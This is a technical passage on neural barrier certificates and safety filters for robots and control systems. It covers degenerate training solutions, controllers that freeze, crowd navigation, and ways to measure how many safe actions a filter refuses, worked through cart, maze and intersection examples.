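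The straight-line certificates from the higher-order recipe show this effect on the cart. They certify the states with v ≥ −kp, and the cart can follow the boundary line at position p only if k²p ≤ 1. Suppose a verifier tests longer and longer stretches of track, and each time training lowers k just enough to remove the counterexamples. The share below is always measured in the original box.

| Track checked up to | Largest valid k | Share of the largest safe set in the box |
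|---|---|---|
| p = 1 | 1 | 90% |
| p = 1.5 | 0.82 | 84% |
| p = 2 | 0.71 | 81% |
| p = 50 | 0.14 | 64% |

A counterexample 50 units away lowers the permitted speed next to the wall, because one number controls the permitted speed at both distances. A flexible network could instead keep the line near the wall and add a speed limit further out, as the extended set in the previous section does. Whether it learns this depends on the network and the rest of the loss. Chen and colleagues warned that retraining on counterexamples is not guaranteed in general to bring a certificate closer to a valid one, so the loop may never end.

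Ordinary gradient descent does not lead directly to the shortcut. Adding a constant to B raises the descent expression by c times that constant, so at a sample with a violation, gradient descent on such an offset *lowers* B, which enlarges the certified set. If the penalty applies only where B ≤ 0, its abrupt drop to zero at B = 0 contributes no gradient. But if a designer replaces this hard switch with a smooth one, for example by multiplying the penalty by the sigmoid 1/(1 + e^(kB)), then raising B at B = 0 reduces the loss whenever the violation exceeds 2c/k, which is 0.2 for k = 10 and c = 1. Researchers can also end up with the shortcut if they train many networks and keep the one with the lowest loss, because an empty set always has zero loss in the version that follows the definition.

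### Margins and loose bounds

Safety margins shrink the set more predictably. In the table of values for s, requiring a margin of 0.01 at every unsafe state removed about 5% of the largest safe set. A margin on the descent condition is harder to satisfy. On the curved boundary of the largest safe set, full braking holds B\* exactly constant, so the best certificate fails if training requires B to fall there by even a small fixed amount.

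A verifier with loose bounds has the same effect, because it cannot confirm a condition that holds with no margin. Vertovec and colleagues found that their verifier had to split the state space most finely where B or the descent expression was close to zero. On the cart's parabola, any remaining error in the bounds leaves the result undecided. A designer who treats undecided regions as failures will push the boundary inward even where the certificate is valid.

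How much of the safe set a margin removes depends on how the network changes B\* to satisfy it. If the network only adds a constant, the problem reappears on the new boundary, where full braking again holds B constant, and repeating the correction eventually leaves no safe states in the box. Changing the shape of the boundary removes much less. A certificate that assumes brakes 10% weaker than the real ones, v²/1.8 − p for v < 0, falls at the rate 0.11|v| under full braking and keeps 98% of the largest safe set. Assuming half the real braking power still keeps 88%. The slack disappears only as the cart comes to rest, so a small region next to the wall remains hard to verify.

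Smooth penalties act as an extra margin. Vertovec and colleagues train with softplus, a rounded version of the hinge that never reaches zero. At their setting for the descent term, a sample that meets the condition exactly still incurs a penalty of 0.14 before weighting, while one that meets it with 1 to spare incurs 0.001. Training can therefore keep reducing the loss by adding slack after the condition holds. Their term for safe samples has a much sharper corner, so the penalty for a sample exactly at its margin is only 0.007. With equal weights, this difference favors a conservative certificate. However, Vertovec and colleagues tuned their training settings automatically, and on one standard benchmark they obtained a larger control-invariant set than an earlier method for ReLU networks.

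### The evidence from training runs

A brief search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no published curve of certified-set size against training time, and no ablation that removed the labeled safe states and measured the remaining set. The drift toward small sets is therefore an inference from the form of the loss. A researcher could easily measure it by fixing a list of random states before training and counting at regular intervals how many the network certifies. The two-phase schedule that Vertovec and colleagues use would suit this test. Their network first learns to separate safe from unsafe samples, and the descent term is then added with gradually increasing weight. The certified set has to shrink somewhat in the second phase, because the first phase also labels as safe some states from which no controller could avoid a crash. The researcher would therefore need to count how many other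 states the network stops certifying.

Published results on related questions are mixed. *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints* (2026) trains a certificate together with an auxiliary network on a two-dimensional benchmark, using a range of widths and five random seeds for each. The results suggest that, without a data-fitting term to stabilize it, joint training does not settle at small widths. This instability provides little evidence about the size of the certified set, because the method imposes margins of 0.001 on labeled states to prevent the set from being empty. Zhang and colleagues reported that their certificates maintained their quality across their benchmarks. An empty set would satisfy their boundary term, but their loss also included labeled states from the initial set.

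*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) considers systems with random disturbances, so its certificates bound a probability. B must be non-negative everywhere and at least 1 outside the safe region, and its expected value must not rise from one step to the next. The probability of staying safe from a starting state x₀ is then at least 1 − B(x₀). In the paper's first benchmark, the certificate B = x² guarantees a probability of at least 84% from every permitted starting state. The constant B = 1 satisfies the same three conditions but guarantees 0%. It meets the expected-value condition exactly at every state because that condition has no term like cB to penalize a constant.

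Cao and colleagues monitor a running system and raise an alarm when there is enough statistical evidence that B is rising. In one test, they added a disturbance that made a valid certificate invalid, and 47% of trajectories triggered an alarm. After they retrained the certificate on the collected data, none did. No trajectory left the safe region before or after retraining. In another test, where they retrained the controller as well, alarms fell from 47% to zero and unsafe trajectories from 43% to 0.04%, so the controller had improved.

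Alarm counts alone cannot distinguish a repaired certificate from a useless one, because a constant B never rises and so would never trigger an alarm. Cao and colleagues discourage this collapse with a training penalty that keeps B low at the starting states. They report alarm rates and unsafe trajectories after retraining, but not the values of B at the starting states, which would show how much safety the new certificates guarantee.

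## Certificates that hold because the controller stops the system

Training with the losses in the previous section adjusts only B and keeps the controller π fixed. In joint training, the controller is a second neural network, and each training step adjusts both networks. Where the descent condition fails, training can then remove the violation by changing either B or the controller's action there. On many machines, the change in action that works is braking.

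*Neural Certificates for Safe Control Policies* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2020) describes an early version of the method. Its barrier loss combines the unsafe and descent penalties with a third penalty on B > 0 at starting states the designer chooses. This third penalty rules out the empty certified set, but nothing in the barrier loss depends on where the machine is supposed to go.

### A controller that only brakes

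The controller u = −10v, cut off at ±1, brings the cart to rest from any state and is continuous, as the invariance theorem requires. Under this controller, a cart approaching the wall faster than 0.1 needs v²/2 + 0.005 units of track to stop, and a slower one needs |v|/10. Let B be this stopping distance minus p when v < 0, and −p otherwise. While the cart approaches the wall, the point where it will stop stays the same, so Ḃ = 0. While it moves away, Ḃ = −v < 0. The descent condition therefore holds at every certified state for any α, and the certified set covers about 99.9% of the largest safe set in the usual box.

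But a cart at rest at p = 1.5 stays there forever. If the loss applies the descent penalty everywhere, as in Jin and colleagues' work, the controller has to keep the cart moving wherever B > 0, for the reason given in the previous section, but it can still bring the cart to rest once the state is certified.

The descent penalty pushes the controller to brake more only where a violation remains, and its gradient vanishes once the condition holds, so the barrier loss does not push the controller toward standstill. A controller that crosses the track as fast as safety allows and one that never moves can both have zero loss. The starting weights determine which one training finds, and a network whose outputs start near zero leaves a resting cart almost at rest.

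A penalty on control effort breaks this tie in favor of standing still. *FESSNC* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) trains controllers for systems with random disturbances, using a safety loss that adds the squared control effort to a penalty for barrier violations. For a cart at rest in front of the wall, both terms are zero at u = 0, while full acceleration in either direction adds 1 to the loss at that sample (with unit weight). Coasting away from the wall also adds nothing, so the controller that minimizes this loss can let a moving cart coast but never sets a resting cart in motion. The full method also includes a loss for converging to a target, so this problem arises only when the safety loss is used alone.

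### Witness or deployed controller

A designer can use a braking controller only to prove that some allowed control keeps the system inside the certified set. This does no harm, because full braking certifies the cart's entire largest safe set. The designer can then discard the braking controller and put the certificate in a safety filter. With c = 4, the filter passes every command of the fastest trip from p = 1.5 to p = 0.5, which takes 2.0 units of time. If the braking controller itself is deployed, the cart never leaves p = 1.5.

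The certificate has the same volume in both cases, so a volume measure gives the frozen cart a perfect score. Conversely, a nominal controller can complete the trip in 2.0 units while the certificate beside it marks no state as safe. Random sampling detects an empty set, but detecting freezing requires running the deployed controller from certified states and recording whether it completes the trips that matter. Measuring speed is not quite enough, since an aircraft that cannot stop in the air may circle forever.

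A weak controller can limit what the certificate covers even if it serves only as a witness and is never deployed. If an effort penalty makes the jointly trained controller brake at half strength, the certificate can cover at most 88% of the largest safe set, as calculated earlier.

### Safety and liveness

Computer scientists distinguish safety properties, which require that nothing bad ever happens, from liveness properties, which require that something good eventually happens. *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (Zhou, Wu and Yang, 2026) defines both for a team of robots. Safety means that no robot ever enters its unsafe set, and liveness means that each robot stays in its goal set from some time on.

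No finite observation can disprove liveness the way a single crash disproves safety, because a cart that has waited for an hour may still set off. A deadline makes liveness testable. In *On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Borquez, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) define liveness as reaching a target within a fixed time, and their example is a rocket that must reach its landing pad within one second. To compute the states from which this is possible, they use the same kind of equation that gives the largest safe set, except that the control now steers into the target instead of away from it. The simplest liveness filter leaves the nominal controller alone until the remaining time is just enough to reach the target, then takes over. If the cart had 3 units of time for the trip from p = 1.5 to p = 0.5, this filter would let it idle for one unit and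 then force it to accelerate fully.

A barrier condition requires only safety, so a system that stands still satisfies it at every certified state, meaning wherever B ≤ 0. At standstill the state is constant, so Ḃ = 0 and the inequality Ḃ ≤ −cB becomes 0 ≤ −cB, which holds whenever B ≤ 0. A Lyapunov function V is zero only at the goal and positive elsewhere, so the same inequality for V becomes 0 ≤ −cV at standstill, which is false everywhere except at the goal.

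### Staying close to a nominal controller

The simplest remedy penalizes the squared distance between the trained controller's output and that of a nominal controller that already does the task. Zhou and colleagues combine this term with barrier and Lyapunov penalties. The distance penalty discourages freezing. For example, if the nominal controller starts the cart's trip with u = −1, a controller that keeps the cart still with u = 0 incurs a penalty of 1 at that state.

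The imitation term does not guarantee that the system reaches its goal. A controller can match the nominal one at 99% of the samples and still stop at the only doorway on the route. Where the nominal controller is unsafe, training on a weighted sum of penalties may produce a small barrier violation in exchange for a closer match, so the result still needs verification. If the nominal controller freezes, a controller trained to imitate it learns to freeze too. For their robots, Zhou and colleagues imitate a potential-field controller, which adds a pull toward the target to a push away from obstacles and can stall where the two cancel.

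The robots did move in the simulations. A team of four had 30 seconds to pass three obstacles and reach a target 20 meters away. With the best of three network architectures, their mean speed was 0.687 meters per second, enough to cover 20.6 meters in that time. That architecture also kept the largest minimum distance from obstacles, 0.27 meters compared with 0.11 and 0.09, so the extra clearance did not slow the robots. For a line of vehicles, the certified controller had a 12% higher velocity-tracking error than the nominal one, while the average time to collision rose from 27.4 to 27.9. That average can rise simply because vehicles stay farther behind one another. Neither figure shows what share of runs were safe or what share succeeded.

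### Adding a condition for reaching the goal

Jin and colleagues train a Lyapunov-like function V alongside B. V must be zero or negative somewhere inside the goal set and nowhere outside it, and it must satisfy its own descent condition. They state that if both functions meet their definitions, the controlled system never enters the unsafe set and converges to the goal.

Their experiments show that the goal condition alone is not enough to keep the system safe. They first used only the Lyapunov-like function to train a controller for a cart balancing a pole. All five simulated trajectories converged to the goal, but four passed through the unsafe region on the way. When they trained with both functions, the trajectories from the same starting states stayed safe and reached the goal. The main results do not include a test with the barrier loss alone, so they do not measure how often training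 without a goal produces a frozen controller.

The goal loss also has a useless minimum at V = 0 everywhere. V is then zero on the goal and not negative elsewhere, and V̇ + V = 0, so the loss is zero for every controller, including one that only brakes. The definition excludes this function because it requires V to be positive outside the goal, but the loss penalizes only negative values there. Requiring V to exceed a small margin outside the goal would eliminate it. The published controllers reached their goals, so those runs did not end in this minimum.

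Sampling weakens the condition further. The loss that Jin and colleagues minimize averages the descent expression over all samples and penalizes the average only if it is positive. Fast progress at some states can therefore offset a lack of progress at others. A separate grid check is meant to detect this, but it uses 500 points per set. For their drone, which has six state variables, that is fewer than three points along each coordinate.

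Even when both functions are valid, there may be no single control that satisfies both inequalities at a given state. In the *FESSNC* experiments, the BALSA method, which needs both functions in advance, performed poorly at swinging up a double pendulum. Zhang and colleagues explain that with functions chosen beforehand, there may be no controller that is both safe and stable. They prove that for any barrier function with a bounded safe region, some compatible function for convergence exists. The proof assumes that the control acts directly on every state variable. The cart does not meet this assumption, because its controller can change the velocity only gradually.

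A table in the same paper compares the safety and success rates of *FESSNC* and four other learned controllers. Each had to steer a simulated bicycle, disturbed by noise, to a target without crossing a circular wall.

| Controller | Safe runs | Successful runs | Control energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| FESSNC | 100% | 100% | 1.5 |
| SYNC | 90% | 90% | 1.8 |
| RSMC+ICNN | 90% | 90% | 1.8 |
| NNDMC | 100% | 60% | 2.6 |
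| RSMC | 10% | 0% | 14.5 |

NNDMC tied with the best method on safety rate but failed the task in 40% of its runs, which a table of safety rates alone would not show. It may have missed the target or failed to stay there. It probably did not freeze, since it used more energy than the controllers that succeeded more often. All the rates are multiples of 10%, which suggests a small number of runs.

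### Reach-avoid certificates

A reach-avoid certificate marks the states from which a controller can reach a goal without passing through an unsafe state. Zhou and colleagues build theirs from a Lyapunov function and a barrier function for each robot. If the cart's goal is to rest at p = 0.5, every state in the largest safe set qualifies, because the cart can always brake first and then travel to the goal. With a deadline of 2 time units, a resting cart qualifies only if it starts between the wall and p = 1.5.

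A frozen controller cannot satisfy this condition from a state outside the goal, but other useless solutions remain. The certified set can be empty unless the designer specifies starting states that it must contain. If the goal set is so large that it includes those states, a controller that stands still satisfies the condition. The guarantee also covers only one trip. Under the definition that Zhou and colleagues use, a robot that has reached its goal stays there, so a cart that shuttles between two stations needs a certificate for each leg.

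The proof also depends on the model. Zhou and colleagues verify the conditions on a neural approximation of the dynamics in discrete time, and add margins for the errors from the approximation and the discretization. They measure the approximation error only at the points of a grid, so the guarantee is valid only if the error is no larger between those points. Training and verification from scratch took about 37 minutes for three vehicles and two hours for six, and did not finish for thirty. To avoid repeating this work for larger groups, they prove that those with the same local structure can reuse the small group's certificate.

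### Filters that get stuck at run time

A system can also stop without being trained to. Vlantis, Bridgeman and Zavlanos (2021) note in *Failing with Grace* that conflicts between a reference controller and a barrier certificate may create unwanted equilibria, states where the combined system comes to rest away from its goal.

For example, a controller directly sets the velocity of a point robot on a plane. A round obstacle of radius 1 is centered on the line between the robot and its goal, and the nominal controller always directs the robot straight toward the goal. The certificate is B = 1 − r², where r is the distance from the obstacle's center. It certifies every state outside the obstacle, which is the most any certificate could include. With c = 1, the filter limits the speed toward the center to (r² − 1)/(2r). This limit is 1.33 at r = 3, 0.10 at r = 1.1 and zero at the surface. The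 nominal command has no sideways component for the filter to keep, so the robot creeps up to the obstacle and stays there.

A slight sideways push is enough for the robot to slide around a round obstacle, but the robot gets stuck more firmly at a long flat wall. The filter removes only the motion into the wall, and the rest of the command pulls the robot back to the point on the wall nearest the goal.

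Training a better controller does not remove the problem entirely. The robot has to pass the obstacle on the left from some starting positions and on the right from others, and under a continuous controller there must be at least one starting position in between from which it does neither. A reach-avoid certificate for such a controller has to exclude those positions. A controller can avoid this limitation by switching abruptly or storing which side it chose.

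A robot may stand still because of its safety filter or because its controller learned to freeze in training, and the two cases need different repairs. A designer can tell them apart by giving the stuck robot another nominal command, such as a waypoint to one side of the obstacle. If the filter caused the stall, the robot drives off. A controller that learned to freeze either doesn't take a nominal command or ignores it, and needs retraining with a task term in the training objective.

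### The freezing robot problem

The best-known example of standstill at run time comes from robots in crowds. *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes planners that treat every path forward as unsafe once the surroundings become complex enough. The robot then stops or makes needless evasive movements, although a usable path typically exists. These planners predict people's movements and do not use learned certificates, but an over-conservative filter has the same result.

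An obvious possible cause of stopping is uncertainty about where people will walk, which leads planners to put large forbidden zones around them. In a rough calculation where people stand at random and the robot keeps 1 meter from each, 53% of the floor is free at 0.2 people per square meter, 18% at 0.55 and 4% at 1. The free floor breaks up into separate pockets well before it runs out.

In his thesis, *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, Trautman (2013) argues that better prediction alone does not solve the problem, because a robot can freeze even if it knows every person's path exactly. When people walk toward it shoulder to shoulder, there is no gap, and a planner that treats their paths as fixed has to go around the whole group, although in reality the people would make room. During one run in a university cafeteria, the extra caution caused a collision when a robot hit a wall while trying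 to get out of people's way.

Trautman therefore built a planner that predicts how people and the robot adjust to each other, and compared it with other planners in 488 runs in the cafeteria. It performed about as well as human operators steering the robot remotely, at densities approaching 1 person per square meter. A planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often, so the cooperative planner did not make progress by taking more risks.

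*Beyond Omakase* (2025), a study of guide robots for blind people, calls the freezing robot problem an ongoing challenge and attributes it to inflated zones around pedestrians. *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (2024) argues that the usual definition is too narrow because it covers only complete stops. It cites one experiment in which performance fell by a factor of three between 0.2 and 0.55 people per square meter, and another in which robots did not stop completely until the density reached 0.55. A test that counts only complete stops would miss most of that loss.

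## Measuring how many safe actions a filter refuses

A safety filter can slow a machine down even if its certified set contains every safe state. On the cart, for example, a small c makes the filter brake early without changing the certified set. The set's volume does not reflect this, so researchers also count the safe actions that a filter refuses, meaning those it replaces with a different action.

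### The perfect filter

The natural reference point is the perfect safety filter, which Oh and colleagues define for systems that take one action per time step. In their definition, an action is safe if every state that can follow it lies in the largest safe set. From any state in that set, the perfect filter meets two conditions:

- It always outputs a safe action.
- If the proposed action is safe, it outputs that action unchanged.

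The definition allows any safe replacement, so two perfect filters can differ in how strongly they correct an unsafe action.

Which actions are safe depends on how long the system holds each one. In continuous time, as Borquez and colleagues show, every allowed control is safe strictly inside the largest safe set, because no control can move the system across the boundary instantly. Some controls become unsafe only on the boundary. For example, a cart at p = 4 that approaches the wall at speed 2 can accelerate toward it at full strength for a moment and still stop in time. If the cart holds each command for half a unit of time, accelerations below about −0.82 leave too little room to brake. Refusal rates from experiments with different time steps are therefore hard to compare.

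When computing the largest safe set would take too much computation, researchers simulate the proposed action, followed by a backup controller such as full braking. If the backup brings the machine to a safe stop, the action was safe. Oh and colleagues use this test as a filter for a simulated car in a benchmark with more than 40 observed quantities, where coming to a stop is known to be safe. The same test can check a filter's refusals, but it gives only a lower bound on the number of safe actions refused, as with omitted states.

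### What to count

The most direct measure is the share of safe actions that the filter refuses, over some collection of states and actions. The perfect filter refuses none in any state. For the cart at p = 4 and speed 2, all accelerations between −1 and 1 are safe if the cart holds them only briefly. With c = 0.5, the filter demands an acceleration of at least 0.5, so it refuses 75% of them. It refuses 50% with c = 1 and none with c = 2.

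This share weights every action equally, although a task may depend on a few of them. For example, a filter might replace any acceleration toward the wall with u = 0, but only while the cart's speed is at most 0.01. Averaged over the largest safe set in the usual box, this filter refuses about 0.3% of the safe actions. But a cart at rest can never start moving toward the wall, so it cannot get from p = 1.5 to p = 0.5.

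The intervention rate is the share of time steps at which the filter changes the proposed action. It is easy to record because it doesn't require knowing which actions are safe, but it depends heavily on the nominal controller. If the controller always commands u = −1, a perfect filter that makes the smallest sufficient correction lets the cart move up to the wall and stop there. The filter then has to override every command, so the rate approaches 100% even though it has never refused a safe action. A controller that has learned to stay away from the filter's limits produces a rate near zero, however strict those limits are.

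A filter that intervenes rarely can still lead to a higher total cost. In 2023, Borquez and colleagues compared several filters on a simulated rocket. The least restrictive filter took over only at the last moment and then applied the strongest correction available. A blending filter imposed a constraint at every step, as a CBF filter does, with a constant γ in place of c. With a suitable γ, it achieved a lower total cost than the least restrictive filter. Raising γ loosened the constraint and reduced the cost until γ reached about 1. Above that, the cost rose slightly because the nominal controller could bring the rocket right up to the limit, where it needed a harsher correction.

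The average size of the correction, ‖u − û‖, measures how much the filter changes actions, but it can be small even when the filter stops all movement. If a controller outputs u = −0.05 to start the cart and the filter substitutes u = 0 at each step, the correction is only 0.05, but the cart never moves. By contrast, at p = 2 and speed 2, even the perfect filter has to change u = −1 to u = 1, a correction of 2.

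A researcher can avoid these problems by measuring how much the filter lowers the task success rate, but this figure combines the harm the filter does with the crashes it prevents. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, ran a planner that steers a ball through a simulated maze. It reached 72% of the reachable goals both without a filter and with their best learned filter. Without the filter, the other 28% of attempts ended in a collision. With it, only about 6% did, and 22% ran out of time without a collision. The success rate alone would not show this change, or whether the filter blocked some attempts that would have succeeded and turned an equal number of crashes into successes.

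### A guarantee against needless intervention

Most guarantees for safety filters limit how often the filter allows unsafe actions. In *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee*, Park, Sung and Ahn (2026) prove a guarantee about its interventions. Their filter has no precomputed certificate. At each time step, it predicts the state that the proposed action would lead to and simulates N random control sequences from there. If at least one sequence avoids every obstacle, the filter passes the action and stores the best sequence as a backup. If none does, it discards the action and follows the backup it stored earlier. In their single-robot experiment, every sampled sequence ends with the robot at rest, so the backup can continue indefinitely. The number of samples therefore does not affect safety, but with too few, the filter misses safe sequences and intervenes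 more often.

Park and colleagues call a filter ε-restrictive if it intervenes only where a sequence drawn from its sampling distribution would be safe with probability at most ε. They show that this holds at an intervention with confidence 1 − β if

N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + 1).

For ε = 0.05 and β = 0.001, ln(1/β) is 6.91, and the right side is 40 × 7.91 = 316.3, so the filter needs 317 samples. A simple calculation gives a smaller number, 135. If more than 5% of the sequences are safe, the chance that N independent samples all miss them is below 0.95^N, which is less than 0.001 for N = 135 and about one in ten million for N = 317.

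The theorem bounds the probability of drawing a safe sequence after the refused action. This bound does not limit the share of safe actions refused, or the probability that a refused action was safe, because an action is safe if even one safe sequence follows it, however unlikely the filter is to draw that sequence.

The number of safe actions refused then depends heavily on the sampling distribution, as the cart example shows. Suppose the proposed action would bring the cart to p = 2.1 at speed 2. Full braking takes 2 units of track, so the action is safe. If each sampled sequence holds a single acceleration, drawn evenly between −1 and 1, about 2.4% of the sequences brake hard enough, and 317 samples will almost certainly include one of them. If each sequence instead consists of ten independent random accelerations over the two units of time that the cart needs to stop, fewer than one sequence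 in a billion avoids the wall, so the filter refuses the action. Both filters satisfy the guarantee for ε = 0.05, and so would a filter that sampled only sequences ending in a crash, although it would intervene at every step. Park and colleagues acknowledge that, for this reason, their bound cannot be used as an absolute measure of restrictiveness.

Their experiment confirms this by comparing two ways of sampling action sequences for a robot among obstacles. The cross-entropy method (CEM) fits a single bell-shaped distribution to promising sequences, so its samples tend to pass an obstacle on the same side. Stein variational model predictive control (SV-MPC) maintains several clusters that repel one another and can cover separate routes. They fixed the robot's speed and heading and counted the positions on a fine grid where each filter intervened. At each of those positions, they drew another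 100,000 sequences and recorded the share that were safe.

| ε | Samples N | Interventions, SV-MPC | Interventions, CEM | Highest safe share, SV-MPC | Highest safe share, CEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 379 | 4,717 | 5,794 | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 757 | 4,672 | 5,730 | 0.39% | 0.36% |
| 0.01 | 7,569 | 4,549 | 5,601 | 0.084% | 0.043% |

Every safe share is far below its ε, so both filters meet the guarantee. With 757 samples, CEM intervenes at 1,058 more positions than SV-MPC. SV-MPC therefore found a safe sequence at no fewer than 1,058 of the positions where CEM intervened, which means at least 18% of CEM's interventions refused a safe action. The highest safe share is lower for CEM in every row, so the quantity that the theorem bounds ranks the two filters in the wrong order. Using twenty times as many samples reduced interventions by under 4%, while changing the distribution reduced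 them by almost 19%. In a test run with 757 samples, the robot reached its goal with SV-MPC and got stuck with CEM.

In a second experiment, several simulated vehicles crossed an intersection under a learned controller, with 100 test cases for each number of vehicles. Without the filter, 4 cases with three vehicles, 12 with four and 15 with five ended in a collision. The SV-MPC filter prevented all the collisions, with intervention rates of 8%, 21% and 38%. If the rates count test cases, as the paper's discussion suggests, 4, 9 and 23 of the cases with an intervention would have ended safely without the filter. In each of these, at least the first intervention refused a safe action.

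### What a camera-based filter cannot distinguish

All of these filters use the exact state. A robot with a camera often has only a latent, a list of numbers that a neural network called an encoder produces by compressing images and other sensor readings. The encoder is usually part of a world model, a network that learns to predict how the latent will change after each action, so that a planner can compare actions before the robot takes one.

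A filter that relies only on the latent makes the same decision in any two states that share a latent. If an action is safe in one state and dangerous in the other, the filter must either allow it in both or refuse it in both. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) gives examples from a cooking robot. An ordinary camera image does not show a pan's temperature, and the robot cannot tell whether a bottle is full, so it sees a spill only after it happens. Mootz and colleagues distinguish information missing from the observation from information the encoder discards. A second encoder can recover only the discarded information.

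Mootz and colleagues use logged transitions to measure how conservative a latent forces a filter to be. Each transition consists of a state, an action and a label. The label is "hazard" if a backup controller that took over after the action failed to keep the system safe, and "safe" otherwise. Two camera images almost never produce the same latent, so the method groups similar latents into clusters. It also divides the actions into bins, and each combination of a cluster and a bin is a cell. The overlap is the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains at least one hazard.

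If a filter makes a single decision for each cell and accepts no logged hazard, the fraction of safe transitions it refuses is at least the overlap. To prove this, let cell j contain aⱼ safe transitions and bⱼ hazards. Accepting a cell accepts everything in it, so the filter must refuse every cell with bⱼ ≥ 1, including its aⱼ safe transitions. The sum of aⱼ over these cells, divided by the total number of safe transitions, is the overlap. A filter that refuses only these cells reaches the minimum.

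For example, suppose 100 safe transitions and 10 hazards fall into three cells. The first cell contains 50 safe transitions and no hazards, the second contains 30 and one hazard, and the third contains 20 and nine hazards. Half the safe transitions share a cell with a hazard, so the overlap is 50%. If the filter may accept one hazard, it can accept everything in the second cell, and it then refuses only 20% of the safe transitions. A single unusual hazard can therefore raise the overlap considerably, in this case from 20% to 50%.

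The overlap also depends on the size of the cells. If every transition had its own cell, the overlap would be zero for any latent. The overlap can rank latents only when they have the same data and comparable cells. It gives no lower bound on refusals if the filter can decide differently within a cell.

### Setting a threshold from known hazards

A practical filter uses a trained classifier to give each pair of latent and action a danger score, and refuses the action if the score reaches a threshold. Conformal calibration chooses the threshold so that the filter accepts a new hazard with probability at most δ. The designer collects n hazards not used in training and sets the threshold to their kth-lowest score, where k is δ(n + 1) rounded down.

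The bound assumes that the new hazard comes from the same distribution as the n known ones. Its score is then equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the combined ranking. The filter accepts the hazard only if its score is below the threshold, and the probability of this is at most k/(n + 1), which is at most δ. Mootz and colleagues use 598 hazards and δ = 0.02, so k is 11 and the bound is 1.8%.

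This bound holds for any score, even one unrelated to danger. At a 2% level, a classifier that assigned random scores would satisfy it by refusing about 98% of all actions, safe or not. The guarantee is also an average over all kinds of hazards and applies to one action at a time. If a robot proposes ten hazardous actions in a run and the filter's errors are independent, the chance of accepting at least one can be as high as 18%.

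Designers can make a filter more or less cautious by changing the permitted rate of missed failures. In *AnySafe*, Agrawal, Seo and colleagues (2025) had a robot arm sweep objects across a table while avoiding a region that the user specified with an image. When they lowered the permitted rate from 10% to 1%, the filter intervened earlier and kept the objects farther from the region. They also tested a simulated car for which they could compute the largest safe set on a grid. The calibration allowed a miss rate of 0.5%, but the filter appears to have accepted 8.2% of the unsafe states while refusing 3.4% of the safe ones. (This reading assumes that "positive" in their error table means safe, which fits the reported proportions.) Agrawal and colleagues explain that the guarantee covers only the measure of how closely a state resembles the user's image, not errors in the learned prediction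 of whether the car can still avoid such a state.

A filter can be calibrated on safe examples instead of hazards. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026) does this for language models, using a filter that rejects a token when the estimated chance of a safe completion falls below a threshold. The method uses a held-out set of safe texts to limit the share of safe outputs that the filter alters. The number of unsafe outputs that get through then depends on the quality of the estimate, just as the number of safe actions refused does when a designer calibrates on hazards.

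### The maze experiment

Mootz and colleagues compared three kinds of latent using a ball in a U-shaped maze with a randomly placed block. The encoders received two camera frames and the ball's position and velocity, but only the images showed the block. Each action was five pushes, and the filter replaced a refused action with braking. An action counted as a hazard if the ball touched a wall or the block during the pushes or the braking that followed. The data came from 3,000 episodes of random actions, and about 17% of the transitions were hazards.

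The three designs differ in how they use the safety labels. The planner latent comes from a world model trained without them. The jointly trained latent comes from a world model also trained to predict them. The safety latent comes from a separate, smaller encoder trained with the labels alone, while the planner kept using the original world model. Each latent has the same type of classifier, calibrated to a 2% miss level.

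| Latent | Overlap | Safe actions refused | All hazards accepted | Block hazards accepted | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 96–97% | 30% | 1.8% | 15.3% | 39% |
| Jointly trained | 94–96% | 32% | 2.1% | 11.6% | 32% |
| Safety | 44–46% | 16% | 2.1% | 2.9% | 72% |

Block hazards are unsafe actions that would have been safe without the block. The planner-latent filter refused almost twice as many safe actions as the safety-latent filter, yet it accepted about five times the share of block hazards. Its extra refusals did not help it catch block hazards because its latent contained almost no information about where the block was. This weakness is not visible in the overall miss rate because, judging by the table, block hazards can make up only about an eighth of all hazards. A filter can therefore miss many of them and still meet a 2% average miss rate.

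To test this explanation, Mootz and colleagues built 600 pairs of scenes. Within a pair, the ball and the action were identical, but the block stood in a different place, so the action was hazardous in one scene and safe in the other. The planner-latent filter never separated the two scenes. It refused the action in both scenes of 484 pairs and accepted it in both scenes of the other 116. The filter on the jointly trained latent separated only 10% of the pairs, although that latent had been trained with the labels. The filter on the safety latent separated 86%.

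When the filters ran with the planner, the order was mostly the same. Block contacts ended 11% of all episodes without a filter, 3% with the planner latent and 1% with the safety latent. The planner-latent filter's extra refusals did reduce wall contacts, which ended 37% of episodes without a filter, 6% with the safety latent and about 1% with the planner latent. But the planner-latent filter left the ball stranded in 61% of the episodes with a reachable goal, compared with 22% for the safety latent. Only 109 episodes had a reachable goal, enough to distinguish 39% from 72% but not to detect small differences.

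The safety latent had the least overlap and the fewest refusals, and it still had the least overlap when the number of clusters changed from 100 to 50 or 200. Overlap did not predict the order of the other two designs, since the jointly trained latent had slightly less overlap than the planner latent but more refusals. Overlap is also a poor estimate of how many safe actions a trained filter refuses. On the planner latent, a filter with one decision per cell would have to refuse at least 96% of the safe training actions, while the trained classifier refused 30% of the safe test actions.

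These results come from one environment and one world model. Mootz and colleagues trained the planner latent and the jointly trained latent only once each, and tried only one weight for the safety labels in the joint training, so a different weight might have worked better. In the planner runs, the safety latent used the classifier trained with its encoder, which refused 19% of safe actions in the logged data, not 16%. The conformal guarantee covers the random actions in the log but not the actions a planner chooses. The labels depend on whether the ball could brake in time, so a ball that could have steered around the block but not stopped in front of it counts as a hazard. The refusal figures therefore omit some actions that a perfect filter would allow.

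### Refusals at different miss levels

A single miss level gives only one point on the tradeoff between refusing safe actions and accepting hazards. Mootz and colleagues repeated the calibration at seven levels and included two reference filters, one using only the ball's position and velocity and one using the full state, including the block's exact position. The table gives the percentage of safe actions refused.

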